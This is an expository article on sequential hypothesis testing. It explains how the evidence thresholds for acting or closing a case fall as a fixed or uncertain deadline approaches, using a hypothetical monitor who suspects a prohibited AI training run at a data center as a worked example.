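# Evidence thresholds that fall as a deadline approaches in sequential testing

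## What is a sequential test, and how much evidence does it ask for?

A sequential test is a procedure for deciding between two hypotheses as evidence comes in. After each observation, the tester either settles on one of the hypotheses or takes another observation, so nobody knows at the start how long the test will take. A physician comparing two drugs may want to stop a trial early because one is clearly better, and a factory inspector may want to pass most batches after a quick look and spend time only on the doubtful ones. Sequential testing theory is about how much evidence is enough to stop. In the simplest problems, that amount stays the same throughout the test. If the decision is useful only before a deadline, the amount usually shrinks as the deadline approaches.

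In a hypothetical example, a monitor works for an international agreement that prohibits AI training runs above a certain size. A training run is the weeks or months of computation a developer uses to produce an AI model. The monitor suspects that a prohibited run is under way at a particular data center. Each week brings one new sign, such as a reading of the site's electricity use, that points toward or away from a run. The monitor can act (accuse the operator and have the machines stopped), close the case, or wait a week for the next sign.

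### Updating on the weekly signs

The monitor's belief at any moment is the posterior probability p that the suspicion is true, given all the evidence so far. The arithmetic is easier in odds, which are p/(1 − p). A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11.

Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose a positive sign turns up in 70% of weeks when a run is under way and in 30% of weeks when there is none. A positive sign has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or 7/3, and a negative sign has one of 30/70, or 3/7. One negative therefore cancels one positive, and only the number of positives minus the number of negatives matters.

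Three net positive signs multiply the odds by (7/3)³, or about 12.7. If the monitor starts at a probability of 10%, the odds rise from 0.11 to about 1.41, and the posterior probability is 1.41/2.41, or 58.5%.

| Net positive signs | Odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.05 | 4.5% |
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 20.6% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 1.41 | 58.5% |
| 4 | 3.29 | 76.7% |
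| 5 | 7.68 | 88.5% |

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the signs are independent once the truth is fixed. If a faulty meter produces three high readings in a row, the monitor has only one piece of evidence, and a figure of 58.5% would be far too high.

### What the two errors cost

Whether the monitor should act depends on both the posterior probability and how bad each of two possible mistakes would be. One is a false accusation, where the monitor acts when there is no run, with loss A. The other is a missed violation, where the monitor fails to act in time when there is a run, with loss L.

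Suppose no more waiting is possible. If the monitor acts, there is a probability of 1 − p that the accusation is false, so the expected cost is A(1 − p). If the monitor does nothing, the expected cost is Lp. The two options are equally good when

A(1 − p) = Lp, which gives p = A/(A + L).

This is the terminal threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected loss than doing nothing. Equivalently, the rule is to act when the odds are at least A/L.

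If the two errors are equally bad (L = A), the terminal threshold is 50%. *The Minimax Wiener Sequential Testing Problem* (Ernst and Mei, 2023) uses this special case, in which the best final decision depends only on whether the posterior odds exceed 1. If a missed violation is four times as bad as a false accusation (L = 4A), the terminal threshold is 20%. The monitor needs three net positive signs to act when L = A, but only one when L = 4A. That one sign raises the posterior to 20.6%, so the monitor should act on a suspicion that is probably false.

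That last result follows from the assumption that one missed run is as bad as four false accusations. At 20.6%, acting on five such suspicions would mean about four false accusations and one run stopped. Anyone who finds this intolerable probably thinks a false accusation is more than a quarter as bad as a missed run, in which case A is the value to change.

The formula also holds when correct accusations are expensive, as inspections and confrontations are even when they succeed, because it depends only on differences between outcomes. A is how much worse it is to act than not to act when there is no run, and L is how much worse it is not to act than to act when there is one. If a timely accusation would prevent only half of the harm, L includes only that half.

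### Wald's test

The terminal threshold applies to the last decision. The harder problem of when to stop collecting data arose from weapons testing in the Second World War. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reproduces Friedman's recollection of it. The US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better and fired them in pairs. The standard statistical advice was to fix the number of firings in advance, at 1,000 for example, and to declare one design superior if it won more than 53% of them. A Navy captain, Garret L. Schuyler, objected that this was wasteful because an experienced ordnance officer could often tell which was better after a few hundred rounds.

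Schuyler made the objection to Allen Wallis, who directed research at the Statistical Research Group, a wartime unit at Columbia University. Wallis and Friedman made some progress, then took the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes Wallis's account, in which Wald was unenthusiastic but phoned the next day to say that tests of this kind might exist, though they would probably be weaker than the existing ones. A day later, according to Wallis, Wald phoned again to say that the tests did exist, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to construct them.

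Wald (1945) published the sequential probability ratio test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations so far. If the product reaches an upper cut-off, the tester accepts the suspicion, and if it falls to a lower cut-off, the tester rejects it. Otherwise, the tester takes another observation. The cut-offs depend on the error rates the tester will tolerate. If α is the acceptable chance of a false accusation when there is no run, and β is the acceptable chance of a miss when there is one, Wald's approximate cut-offs are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). With α at 5% and β at 10%, they are 18 and about 0.105. A monitor using these cut-offs would accept the suspicion after four net positive signs (three give a product of 12.7 and four give 29.6) and reject it after three net negative ones.

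In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that any other test whose two error rates are no higher than those of Wald's test needs at least as many observations on average, whether the suspicion is true or false.

*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) added a prior probability and costs to Wald's recipe, which had neither. At each step, the decision-maker can either act or continue sampling. Sampling and wrong actions both have costs, and the best rule is the one with the lowest expected total cost. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick found it by backward induction, which means solving the last decision first, then the one before it, and so on. The statistician Herman Chernoff recalls that this argument got around a serious technical difficulty in Wald and Wolfowitz's proof, and describes it as "essentially the origin of dynamic programming",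 the general method for solving problems that involve a sequence of decisions.

The two approaches lead to the same test. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* explains that, for a given prior, the posterior probability rises and falls with the accumulated likelihood ratio, so a threshold on one is also a threshold on the other. Armitage, in the encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis*, warned that specifying priors and losses for the Bayesian version may be prohibitively difficult in most scientific investigations, a fair worry that applies to the monitor too. But Wald and Wolfowitz showed that every sequential probability ratio test is the best rule for some set of losses and some cost per observation, so a monitor who picks error rates "neutrally" still implicitly takes a position on the costs.

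### Why the thresholds stay constant without a deadline

Suppose for now that the suspected run would continue indefinitely, and that stopping it next year would do as much good as stopping it today. Each week of waiting costs the monitor a fixed amount c for staff and satellite time. Each of the two errors carries a loss of 100 units, so the terminal threshold is 50%.

At three net positive signs the posterior is 58.5%, above the terminal threshold, and acting now has an expected cost of 41.5. The monitor could instead wait one week, then act if the new sign is positive (which raises the posterior to 76.7%) or close the file if it is negative (which lowers it to 37.7%). Under that plan the monitor errs only when the sign is wrong, which happens 30% of the time whether or not there is a run. The expected cost is therefore 30 plus c, the cost of the week, so waiting is better as long as c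 is below 11.5.

The option to wait puts the action threshold above the terminal threshold and the closing threshold below it. The action threshold is the posterior at or above which acting now beats waiting, and the closing threshold is the posterior at or below which dropping the matter beats waiting. The waiting region lies between them. QuantEcon computes an example with a loss of 25 for each error and 1.25 for each observation. The terminal threshold would be 50%, but the best rule is to act at about 79% and close at about 26%. In 500 simulated cases in which the suspicion was false, the decision took 2.82 observations on average and was right 80% of the time. Doubling the loss per observation made decisions quicker and less accurate.

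The waiting region disappears if waiting costs enough. At the terminal threshold, the best immediate decision has an expected cost of AL/(A + L), which is 50 for the monitor. Even an observation that reveals the truth for certain can't save more than that, so the monitor should never wait if a week costs 50 or more.

To see why the thresholds do not move, write J(p) for the lowest expected cost that the monitor can achieve from posterior p onward. It is the smallest of three numbers:

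J(p) = min { Lp, A(1 − p), c + E[J(p′)] }

The first term is the cost of closing the file, the second the cost of acting, and the third the cost of waiting, where p′ is next week's posterior and E is the average over the signs that might arrive. The equation doesn't include the date. The chance that the next sign is positive, 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), depends only on p, and so does the posterior that each sign would produce. The costs A, L and c are the same every week, and the number of weeks ahead is always unlimited. Money already spent on watching doesn't affect the choice, because the monitor can't recover it.

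The monitor therefore faces the same decision at a given posterior, whatever the date. Three positive signs in three weeks leave the monitor with a posterior of 58.5%, and so do thirteen positive and ten negative signs in twenty-three weeks. If it is right to wait in week three, it is also right to wait in week twenty-three, even though many people would feel by then that they had waited long enough.

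It remains to show that the best rule has one threshold on each side and a single waiting region between them. When p is 0 or 1, the monitor knows the truth and waiting only wastes c. The expected cost of waiting is a concave function of p, so its graph never falls below a straight line drawn between two of its points. It is concave because free information cannot raise the expected cost. If someone told the monitor in advance whether the posterior should be 40% or 60%, the monitor could ignore the tip and proceed as if it were 50%, so the average cost with the tip is no higher than the cost without it. The costs of closing and of acting are straight lines. Closing is best at p = 0, and once the line for closing has risen above the concave curve for waiting, it cannot drop back below it. The same argument, run from p = 1 downward, gives the action threshold.

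The result depends on all of its assumptions. Ernst and Mei point out that the classical solutions assume a constant signal-to-noise ratio, which for the monitor means that every week's sign is equally informative. The monitor must also know how informative the signs are. In *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) studied someone who must choose between two options without knowing how different they are. A long run of mixed evidence then suggests that the options differ little, so the range of evidence over which continuing is worthwhile narrows over time even without a deadline. They also showed that if the cost of time can vary freely, some pattern of costs will justify any stopping rule. An observed fall in someone's threshold is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a deadline caused it.

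With a deadline, we can no longer assume an unlimited supply of weeks. In *Grab It Before It's Gone*, Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues (2026) trace the field from Wald onward and find that most of the work they survey assumes an infinite horizon, meaning no deadline. They consider this assumption mathematically convenient but often restrictive in practice. Wald did suggest stopping a test after some large number of observations and taking whichever decision then looked best, but Armitage noted that this changes the test's properties unless the cut-off is very far away.

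At four net positive signs, the monitor's posterior is 76.7%. One more sign cannot change the decision, because even a negative one leaves the posterior at 58.5%, above the terminal threshold, but two negatives in a row would change it. A plan to watch for a week, and for a second week if the first sign is negative, lowers the expected loss from error by about 4.5 units and takes about 1.4 weeks on average, so it is worth following if the charge for each week is less than about 3.2 units. A monitor at 76.7% may therefore have good reason to wait with two weeks left but none with one week left, so the equation must include the date as well as p. If the run is real and nears completion, a monitor that waits too long also loses L, which the fixed weekly charge c does not include.

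## Why does the threshold fall when the last date is known?

Another week of watching is worthwhile only if the sign it brings might change what the monitor does. Two negative signs together can overturn a decision that one can't, as in the case at 76.7%. When only one week is left, its sign has to overturn the decision by itself, and if it can't, watching for that week is wasted. As the weeks run out, fewer decisions can still change, so the monitor has less reason to wait for more evidence.

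Suppose that each error carries a loss of 100 units, each look adds a loss of 5, and the posterior is 70%. Acting now has an expected loss of 30. With one look left, a positive sign would raise the posterior to 84.5%, and a negative sign would lower it to 50%, where acting is as good as closing. The monitor would have no reason not to act after either sign, so waiting would only raise the expected loss to 35.

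With two looks left, a monitor whose posterior falls back to 50% after a negative sign can use the second look, which cuts the expected cost at that point from 50 to 35. A negative sign turns up 42% of the time, so the second look lowers the expected cost of waiting by 0.42 × 15, or 6.3 units, to 28.7. Acting immediately has an expected cost of 30, so at a posterior of 70% the monitor should keep watching with two looks left but act with one.

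### A plan for fewer looks still works with more

The same reasoning gives a general proof. Write Jₙ(p) for the lowest expected cost from posterior p with n looks left. Imagine two monitors at the same posterior, one with n looks left and one with n + 1. The second can copy the first monitor's best plan and never use the extra look. The signs have the same probabilities for both monitors, and looks and errors cost them the same, so the copied plan has the same expected cost. The second monitor may also find something better. Therefore

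Jₙ₊₁(p) ≤ Jₙ(p) for every p.

Waiting with n looks left means paying c and then carrying on with n − 1, so its expected cost is

Wₙ(p) = c + E[Jₙ₋₁(p′)],

where p′ is the posterior after the next sign. One more look can only lower the J on the right or leave it unchanged, so Wₙ₊₁(p) ≤ Wₙ(p). The cost of acting, A(1 − p), and the cost of closing, Lp, do not depend on n. If waiting beats both of them with n looks left, it also beats both with n + 1. The waiting region for n looks therefore lies inside the waiting region for n + 1. Its upper edge, the action threshold, can only fall or stay where it is as the looks run out, and its lower edge, the closing threshold, can only rise or stay where it is.

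The lecture notes *Sequential hypothesis testing* (2023) reach the same result with a slightly different proof. Allowing one look before the last date cannot raise the expected loss, and the same inequality then holds at each earlier step. The proof also works for more than two hypotheses. A monitor choosing among three explanations for a site's electricity use would have three stopping regions, one for each, and none of them would shrink as the last date approached.

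The copying argument holds only if the two monitors are identical except for how many looks they have left. A sign must be as informative in the last week as in the first, and acting on it must prevent as much harm. The monitor must also know exactly how many looks remain, which is impossible if the date is only roughly known. The proof shows only that the action threshold never rises as the date nears; how far it falls, and when, depends on the numbers.

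### Working back from the last date

Backward induction, Blackwell and colleagues' method, gives those numbers. The costs and weekly signs are the same as before, and the signs are right 70% of the time.

**No looks left.** The monitor must act or close, so the terminal threshold of 50% applies.

When one look is left and the posterior p is between 30% and 70%, a positive sign raises p to at least 50% and a negative sign lowers it to at most 50%. The monitor's best plan after looking is therefore to follow the sign, so waiting has an expected loss of 35, with 30 from the risk of error and 5 from the look. Acting immediately has a lower expected loss when 100(1 − p) < 35, or p is above 65%. Closing immediately has a lower expected loss when p is below 35%. Outside the 30% to 70% range, no single sign can change the decision, so looking only adds 5 units of loss. The waiting region therefore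 runs from 35% to 65%.

**Two looks left.** The new action threshold will be somewhere above 65%, so take a posterior of about 70%. After a positive sign the monitor acts, and this is a mistake if there is no run. The chance of a positive sign with no run behind it is 0.3(1 − p), so this branch adds 30(1 − p) to the expected cost. A negative sign has probability 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p), or 0.7 − 0.4p. It brings the posterior back to around 50%, where the monitor has one look left and an expected cost of 35. Altogether, waiting costs

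5 + 30(1 − p) + 35(0.7 − 0.4p) = 59.5 − 44p.

Setting this equal to 100 − 100p gives 56p = 40.5, so the action threshold is 72.3%. A negative sign at that threshold would lower the posterior to 52.8%, which is inside the one-look waiting region, as the calculation assumed.

With three looks left, the calculation is the same except that a negative sign now leaves the posterior at 52.8% with two looks remaining. The next sign would move it to 72.3% or 32.4%. Only one look would then remain, and both values are outside the waiting region for that case, so the monitor would stop. The expected cost at 52.8% is therefore still 35, and the third look doesn't change the action threshold of 72.3%.

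If the posterior is 52.8% with three looks left, another negative sign takes it to 32.4% with two left. Continuing is now worthwhile at that point, because 32.4% is above the two-look closing threshold of 27.7%. This lowers the expected cost at 52.8% from 35 to 33.7 and raises the action threshold with four looks left to 73.5%.

Each closing threshold is 1 minus the corresponding action threshold, so it needs no separate calculation. The two errors are equally bad and the signs are equally reliable in both directions, so swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the problem unchanged.

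| Looks left | Closing threshold | Action threshold | Lowest expected cost from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 35% | 65% | 35 |
| 2 | 27.7% | 72.3% | 35 |
| 3 | 27.7% | 72.3% | 33.7 |
| 4 | 26.5% | 73.5% | 33.7 |
| Unlimited | 26.1% | 73.9% | 32.8 |

Nearly all of the fall happens in the last two steps. With four looks left, the action threshold is still within half a percentage point of its value with no deadline. *Sequential hypothesis testing* gives a simple bound that helps explain why. With no deadline, the average number of looks under the best rule can't exceed the expected cost of deciding immediately divided by the cost of a look, since otherwise the looks alone would cost more than an immediate decision. Starting from 50%, the bound is ten looks and the true average is about 3.4, so a deadline many weeks away rarely cuts the testing short.

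How the threshold falls also depends on how informative each look is. *Dynamic Programming Lecture #12*, a set of slides on the same recursion, illustrates Bayes' rule with a much more accurate signal, one that is correct 99% of the time. One observation moves a probability of one third to 98% or to 0.5%. With that signal and the monitor's costs, the action threshold is 94.6% with two or more looks left, 94% with one, and 50% with none. A monitor that expects evidence this strong should therefore require near-certainty until it has taken its last look, after which even odds are enough to justify acting.

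Ignoring the deadline can substantially increase the expected loss. Suppose a monitor starts at 50%, has three looks, and uses the no-deadline threshold of 73.9% throughout, closing the file if the posterior hasn't reached it by the last date. In 21% of cases, this monitor ends at 70% and closes the file, with an expected loss of 70, when acting would have reduced it to 30. This mistake raises the average loss by 8.4 units, from 33.7 to 42.1. A monitor allowed only one look would do better, with an average loss of 35.

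### When the evidence arrives continuously

When signs arrive weekly, the thresholds move in jumps. Gapeev and Peskir (2004), in *The Wiener sequential testing problem with finite horizon*, solved the version in which evidence arrives continuously. The monitor watches a running total, such as the electricity a site has used above its normal level. The total drifts at one known rate if the suspicion is true and at another if it is false, with random noise (a Wiener process, also called Brownian motion) added. Watching costs c per unit of time, and the monitor must decide by a fixed date T.

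Under the best rule, the monitor acts when the posterior reaches an upper curve and closes when it reaches a lower one. Gapeev and Peskir proved that both curves are continuous, and that the upper one falls and the lower one rises as T approaches. The curves stay between the constant thresholds that would apply without a deadline, and they meet on the last date at the terminal threshold, A/(A + L).

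The direction of the curves follows from the copying argument. How the posterior moves from here depends on its current level, not on the date, so a monitor with two months left can follow any plan open to a monitor with one month left, at the same expected cost. The lowest achievable cost at a given posterior can therefore only rise or stay the same as T approaches. The cost of stopping at that posterior does not change, so if stopping there is right today, it is right on every later date.

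Finding the curves is much harder than finding their direction. Inside the waiting region, the lowest expected cost V(t, p) satisfies

∂V/∂t + ½ s² p²(1 − p)² ∂²V/∂p² + c = 0,

where s measures how far apart the two drifts are relative to the noise. The equation balances three effects over a short interval: the loss of time before the deadline, the benefit of the posterior's movement, and the charge for watching. The factor p(1 − p) appears because the posterior moves most when the monitor is unsure and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Mathematicians call this a free-boundary problem, because the region in which the equation holds is itself unknown.

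What comes out is a pair of integral equations. Write b(t) for the upper curve and a(t) for the lower one. At the upper curve the monitor is indifferent between acting and waiting, and the condition for this is

A(1 − b(t)) = E[min{Lp_T, A(1 − p_T)}] + c × (expected time between the curves before T),

with the posterior starting from b(t) and running on to its value p_T at the last date. The lower curve satisfies the same equation with La(t) on the left and the posterior starting from a(t). Each equation involves both curves at every later date, so neither can be solved without the other. No closed formula for the curves is known. In practice one computes them numerically from T backward, much as in the table.

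With weekly signs, a look isn't worth taking even at 50% if the charge for it exceeds 20 units, so the waiting region can vanish before the deadline. But Ekström and Vaicenavicius (2018) proved in *Bayesian Sequential Testing of the Drift of a Brownian Motion* that with continuous evidence and equal penalties for the two errors, waiting at 50% always beats stopping while any time remains. Over a very short interval, the posterior typically moves by an amount proportional to the square root of the interval, while the charge is proportional to the interval itself, so for a short enough interval the movement is worth more than the charge. Away from 50%, the monitor gains nothing from a movement too small to change the decision, so the curves close in as time runs out.

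Ekström and Vaicenavicius also showed that the curves for a finite deadline widen toward the no-deadline thresholds as the date moves further away, which the weekly example suggests too. They were mainly interested in a monitor who is unsure both how strong the evidence should be and which way it should point. The copying argument doesn't cover this case directly, because a posterior of 70% after two weeks may respond differently to the next sign than a posterior of 70% after twenty. They found that the later posterior responds less, so the thresholds still close in. They admit that an intuitive argument for this is hard to find, since two effects work against each other. As the monitor learns, more of the remaining possibilities lie close to the dividing line, where a little evidence might tip them over. But those possibilities are also harder to tell apart, and this second effect is larger.

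The theory is less complete for evidence that arrives in separate pieces. In *Bayesian Sequential Composite Hypothesis Testing in Discrete Time*, Ekström and Wang (2021) considered a tester who wants to know whether an unknown rate is above or below a given level. They proved that, for yes-or-no signs like the monitor's, the thresholds move toward each other over time whatever the tester believed at the start. They conjecture that the same is true for a much wider family of signals, but found neither a general proof nor a counterexample.

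### The thresholds do not fall to zero

The threshold falls because waiting has no value at the deadline. Earlier, the monitor demands an extra margin of evidence before acting because more evidence is on the way. The deadline removes only that margin, leaving the terminal threshold. A slight suspicion is still not enough to act on, even though there will be no second chance, because a false accusation does as much harm on the last day as it would have done earlier.

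The closing threshold rises for the same reason. Suppose a missed violation carries a loss of 400 units and a false accusation a loss of 100, so the terminal threshold is 20%. If signs are weekly and each look adds a loss of 5 units, the same backward induction gives the following thresholds.

| Looks left | Close at or below | Act at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6% | 48.8% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 34.2% |
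| 0 | 20% | 20% |

With two looks left, a monitor should keep watching whether its posterior is 40% or 10%. With one look left, it should accuse at 40% and drop the case at 10%. The approaching deadline makes the monitor quicker to accuse if the posterior is above 20% and quicker to dismiss if it is below. People who argue for acting on thin evidence because time is short tend to have accusation in mind, but the same reasoning supports dropping a weak suspicion.

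### Why late decisions are less accurate

If the prior and the likelihood ratios are correct, 84.5% of accusations made at a posterior of 84.5% will be justified. So when the action threshold falls over time, late accusations are wrong more often than early ones, and when the closing threshold rises, so are late dismissals.

A monitor starts at 50% with three looks, and each error again carries a loss of 100. After one sign the posterior is 70% or 30%, and with two looks left the monitor continues. If the second sign agrees with the first, the posterior reaches 84.5% or 15.5% and the monitor stops. This happens in 58% of cases, and those decisions are right 84.5% of the time. In the other 42%, the two signs cancel, the posterior returns to 50%, and the monitor takes the last look and follows it. Those decisions are right only 70% of the time, even though they use three signs rather than two.

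The monitor's late decisions are less accurate because the cases still open by then are the ones with conflicting evidence, not because the monitor is careless. The monitor makes the same decisions as someone who always takes three looks and follows the majority, so both are right 78.4% of the time overall. But the monitor stops early when the third sign can't change the majority, and so needs only 2.42 looks on average.

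The pattern disappears when there is no deadline and the threshold stays at 73.9%. Starting from 50%, the monitor would continue until two more signs pointed one way than the other, and it would be right 84.5% of the time whether that took two weeks or twenty.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, proved the general version for continuous evidence and thresholds that are symmetric between the two options. Suppose that the decision-maker stops when the accumulated signal reaches a distance b(t) from zero in either direction. The odds that a decision made at time t is right are then

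exp(δb(t)/α²),

where δ is the strength of the signal and α measures the noise. Accuracy falls over time if and only if b(t) falls, and it is constant if and only if b(t) is constant. Fudenberg and colleagues contrast this with stopping at a time that has nothing to do with the evidence, as when an outsider calls for an answer on a random date. In that case later decisions are more accurate, because they use more information. When the decision-maker chooses when to stop, clear cases leave early, and this selection works against the gain from extra information. With a constant boundary the two effects cancel exactly.

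When one kind of error is worse than the other, it is better to measure the accuracy of accusations and dismissals separately. If a missed violation is four times as bad as a false accusation and evidence arrives continuously, accusations made just before the deadline would be right about 20% of the time and dismissals about 80%. Both figures are lower than they were earlier in the case. Overall accuracy in the final weeks could still rise if most of the late decisions were dismissals, so it is a poor guide to how far a monitor's threshold for accusing has fallen.

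## What if the last date is only roughly known?

The exact week in which a training run will end is rarely certain. If the run is expected to finish some time in the next two months, a monitor can't count the looks it has left, but it can still estimate the hazard rate h, the chance that the deadline falls in the next week given that it has not yet passed. The shape of the threshold depends on whether the hazard rises, stays level or drops.

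To bring the hazard into the equation, the example has to change a little. Suppose the site is openly training a model, and the suspicion is that the run is larger than the agreement allows. The monitor must rule on this before the run finishes. If the run finishes first, the loss is d, whichever ruling would have been right. Waiting one week then has an expected cost of

W(p) = c + h·d + (1 − h)·E[J(p′)],

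where J is again the lowest expected cost. The same expression can be written as c + E[J(p′)] + h(d − E[J(p′)]), so the hazard works like a surcharge on the price of a look. The surcharge is h times the difference between being too late and carrying on.

As before, let the loss be 100 units for a wrong ruling and 5 for a look, with signs that are right 70% of the time. Let d also be 100. Following the next sign gives an expected loss of 30 units from error, so the surcharge is 70h. At a hazard of 10%, the surcharge is 7 units, which more than doubles the loss from a look, from 5 units to 12. A known last date is the special case in which the hazard is zero until the last week, when it jumps to 1. This is why the threshold in the earlier example barely moved until the last two looks.

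### Three kinds of uncertainty about the finish

Suppose first that the run is equally likely to finish in each of the next eight weeks. The chance of a finish in week one is 1/8. If the run is still going after that, seven weeks remain, so the chance of a finish in week two is 1/7. The chance keeps rising for as long as the run continues, to 1/6 in week three and eventually to 1 in week eight.

A memoryless finish has the same hazard every week. A run that is still going has the same chance of ending that week, say one in eight, however long it has already lasted. This might roughly describe a run that will end when its funding is cut, if the chance of a cut stays the same from week to week.

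The possible last dates may also fall into two groups that are far apart. Suppose a run has a 30% chance of being short and ending in week one, two or three (with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 15%). Otherwise, it is long and equally likely to end in week seven or eight. The table gives the hazard for each week.

| Week | Equally likely in each week | Memoryless | Two possible dates |
|---|---|---|---|
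| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 20% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 6 | 33.3% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 7 | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 12.5% | 100% |

These hazards give the following action thresholds at the start of each week. The closing threshold is again 100% minus the action threshold, so an entry of 50% means there is no waiting region and the monitor should rule at once.

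| Week | Equally likely in each week | Memoryless | Two possible dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 56.3% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 55% | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| 3 | 53.3% | 56.3% | 53.9% |
| 4 | 51% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| 5 | 50% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| 6 | 50% | 56.3% | 65% |
| 7 | 50% | 56.3% | 50% |
| 8 | 50% | 56.3% | 50% |

When every week is equally likely to be the last, the monitor should decide by the start of week five, even though the run may go on for another four weeks. At a posterior of 50%, another look lowers the expected loss from error by 20 units. It also adds 5 + 70h units of expected loss, where h is the hazard, so it stops being worthwhile once h passes about 21%.

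Uncertainty about the last date raises the monitor's expected loss. A run that is equally likely to finish in any of eight weeks lasts 4.5 weeks on average. If the monitor knew that the run would finish in week five, it could take four looks and start with a threshold of 73.5% rather than 56.3%. Starting from a posterior of 50%, its expected loss is 43.8 units when all eight weeks are equally likely. If it always knew the exact week in advance, its loss would average about 36 units across the eight possibilities. Knowing the schedule therefore reduces the expected loss by nearly 8 units, more than a single look adds, even though the schedule has no bearing on whether the suspicion is true.

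### When the hazard never falls

Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved the general result for a hazard that rises or stays level. They were interested in laboratory subjects who must answer before time runs out. Even if the experimenter fixes the deadline, a subject with an imperfect sense of time experiences it as random. The loss from one trial is

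loss = 1[wrong decision, made before D] + c·τ + d·1[D comes first],

where D is the random deadline, τ is the time at which the trial ends, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A wrong decision costs 1, so c and d are measured in units of one error. (The tables above use c = 0.05 and d = 1.) Frazier and Yu require d to be at least 0.5, which is the expected loss from a pure guess. Under that condition it is never better to let the deadline pass than to guess, while a cheaper deadline can reverse the result, as the next section explains.

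They prove that the waiting region each week is either empty or a single interval, and that it lies inside the previous week's region. The proof extends the copying argument for a known date. If the hazard never falls, a monitor in week three who copies the plan of one in week four faces a hazard no higher at any step, so the deadline is no more likely to interrupt the plan. Therefore, if waiting is worthwhile at a given posterior in week four, it is also worthwhile at that posterior in week three.

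The condition on the hazard is fairly mild. It holds whenever the logarithm of the date's probability density is concave, as it is for normal, uniform and exponential distributions (the exponential is the continuous version of the memoryless case). It also holds for gamma distributions whose standard deviation is no larger than their mean. Frazier and Yu point out that distributions with several separate peaks violate it, as the two-date example does.

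They also computed the thresholds for a tester who sees much weaker signs than the monitor's. A sign is positive with probability 0.55 under one hypothesis and 0.45 under the other. The penalty is 0.001 for each step of delay and 2 for missing the deadline. The deadline has a gamma distribution with a mean of 40 steps and a standard deviation of 1. They then varied one setting at a time.

With the mean held at 40, a larger standard deviation brought the thresholds closer together and made them fall earlier, because the deadline was now more likely to come early in the trial. In this set-up, one sign reduces the chance of error from 0.5 to 0.45 at best, so the waiting region vanishes once the hazard passes about 3%. The hazard reaches that level at about step 38 with a standard deviation of 1, but would reach it at about step 30 with a standard deviation of 10, so the tester would lose about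 eight steps of possible evidence because the date is less certain.

Moving the mean deadline from 40 to 30 or 25 shifted the thresholds earlier. Raising the penalty for missing the deadline also shifted them earlier, but only weakly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the penalty. By the same calculation as before, raising the penalty from 2 to 1,000 makes the waiting region end only about two steps earlier. When the date is known this precisely, there is little risk in waiting until shortly before it, however large the penalty.

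Raising the cost per step to 0.002 or 0.004 moved the thresholds toward 50%, as it does when there is no deadline. In their closing discussion, Frazier and Yu mistakenly list a higher time cost among the things that push the thresholds outward. Their plots show the opposite, as does the equation for W(p), in which a larger c can only make waiting less attractive.

### When the hazard is constant

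If the deadline is memoryless, the thresholds stay constant. A run with a hazard of 12.5% a week will eventually end with probability 1, but while it continues, the monitor faces the same problem every week, just as it would without a deadline. This contradicts a proposition Frazier and Yu added to their theorem, that the waiting region must at some point disappear if the deadline is certain to arrive eventually.

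The mistake is the proof's assumption that the hazard of any deadline certain to arrive must approach 1. The rest of the proof does show that the waiting region is empty whenever c + d·h exceeds 1/2. A hazard that rises high enough and stays there will therefore close the region, as in the first column of the table. The main theorem still holds because it only rules out a waiting region that grows, not one that stays constant.

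Dayanik and Yu (2013), in *Reward-Rate Maximization in Sequential Identification under a Stochastic Deadline*, proved that with a memoryless deadline and given costs, the best rule stays the same until the deadline arrives. With two hypotheses, the rule consists of a constant lower threshold and a constant upper one. In their numerical examples, cutting the hazard from 10% per step to 1% widened the waiting region. The monitor's waiting region also widens as the hazard falls. Its action threshold is 56.3% at a constant hazard of 12.5%, 63.1% at 5%, and 73.9% with no deadline.

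Dayanik and Yu also allowed for a fixed delay between making a decision and registering it, during which the deadline might arrive. For the monitor, this delay is the response time, from deciding to act until the action takes effect. If the response takes two weeks and the hazard is 12.5% a week, an order to stop the machines has a 77% chance of taking effect before the run ends. That chance is lower than for an immediate response, but it is the same every week because the hazard is constant, so the thresholds still don't change.

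### When the hazard falls

*Under Pressure* (Camboni and Durandard, 2024) gives a more general result that covers both rising and falling hazards. It considers problems in which evidence arrives continuously and the costs, speed of learning and deadline pressure may all change over time. The value of such a problem is the best expected result the decision-maker can achieve from a given posterior. The waiting region shrinks whenever this value is falling and grows whenever it is rising. For a monitor that counts losses, a falling value means that J(p) is rising.

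As with a known date, the expected loss from ruling at a given posterior stays fixed, so the thresholds can move only if the expected loss under the best plan changes.

Proving that the thresholds move is harder than proving that they never move the wrong way. At a threshold, the values of waiting and stopping must be equal and have the same slope. Camboni and Durandard use this to argue by contradiction. If a threshold stayed flat for a while, the slope of the value of waiting there would have to change over time, but the slope of the value of stopping is fixed, so the two slopes could not stay equal.

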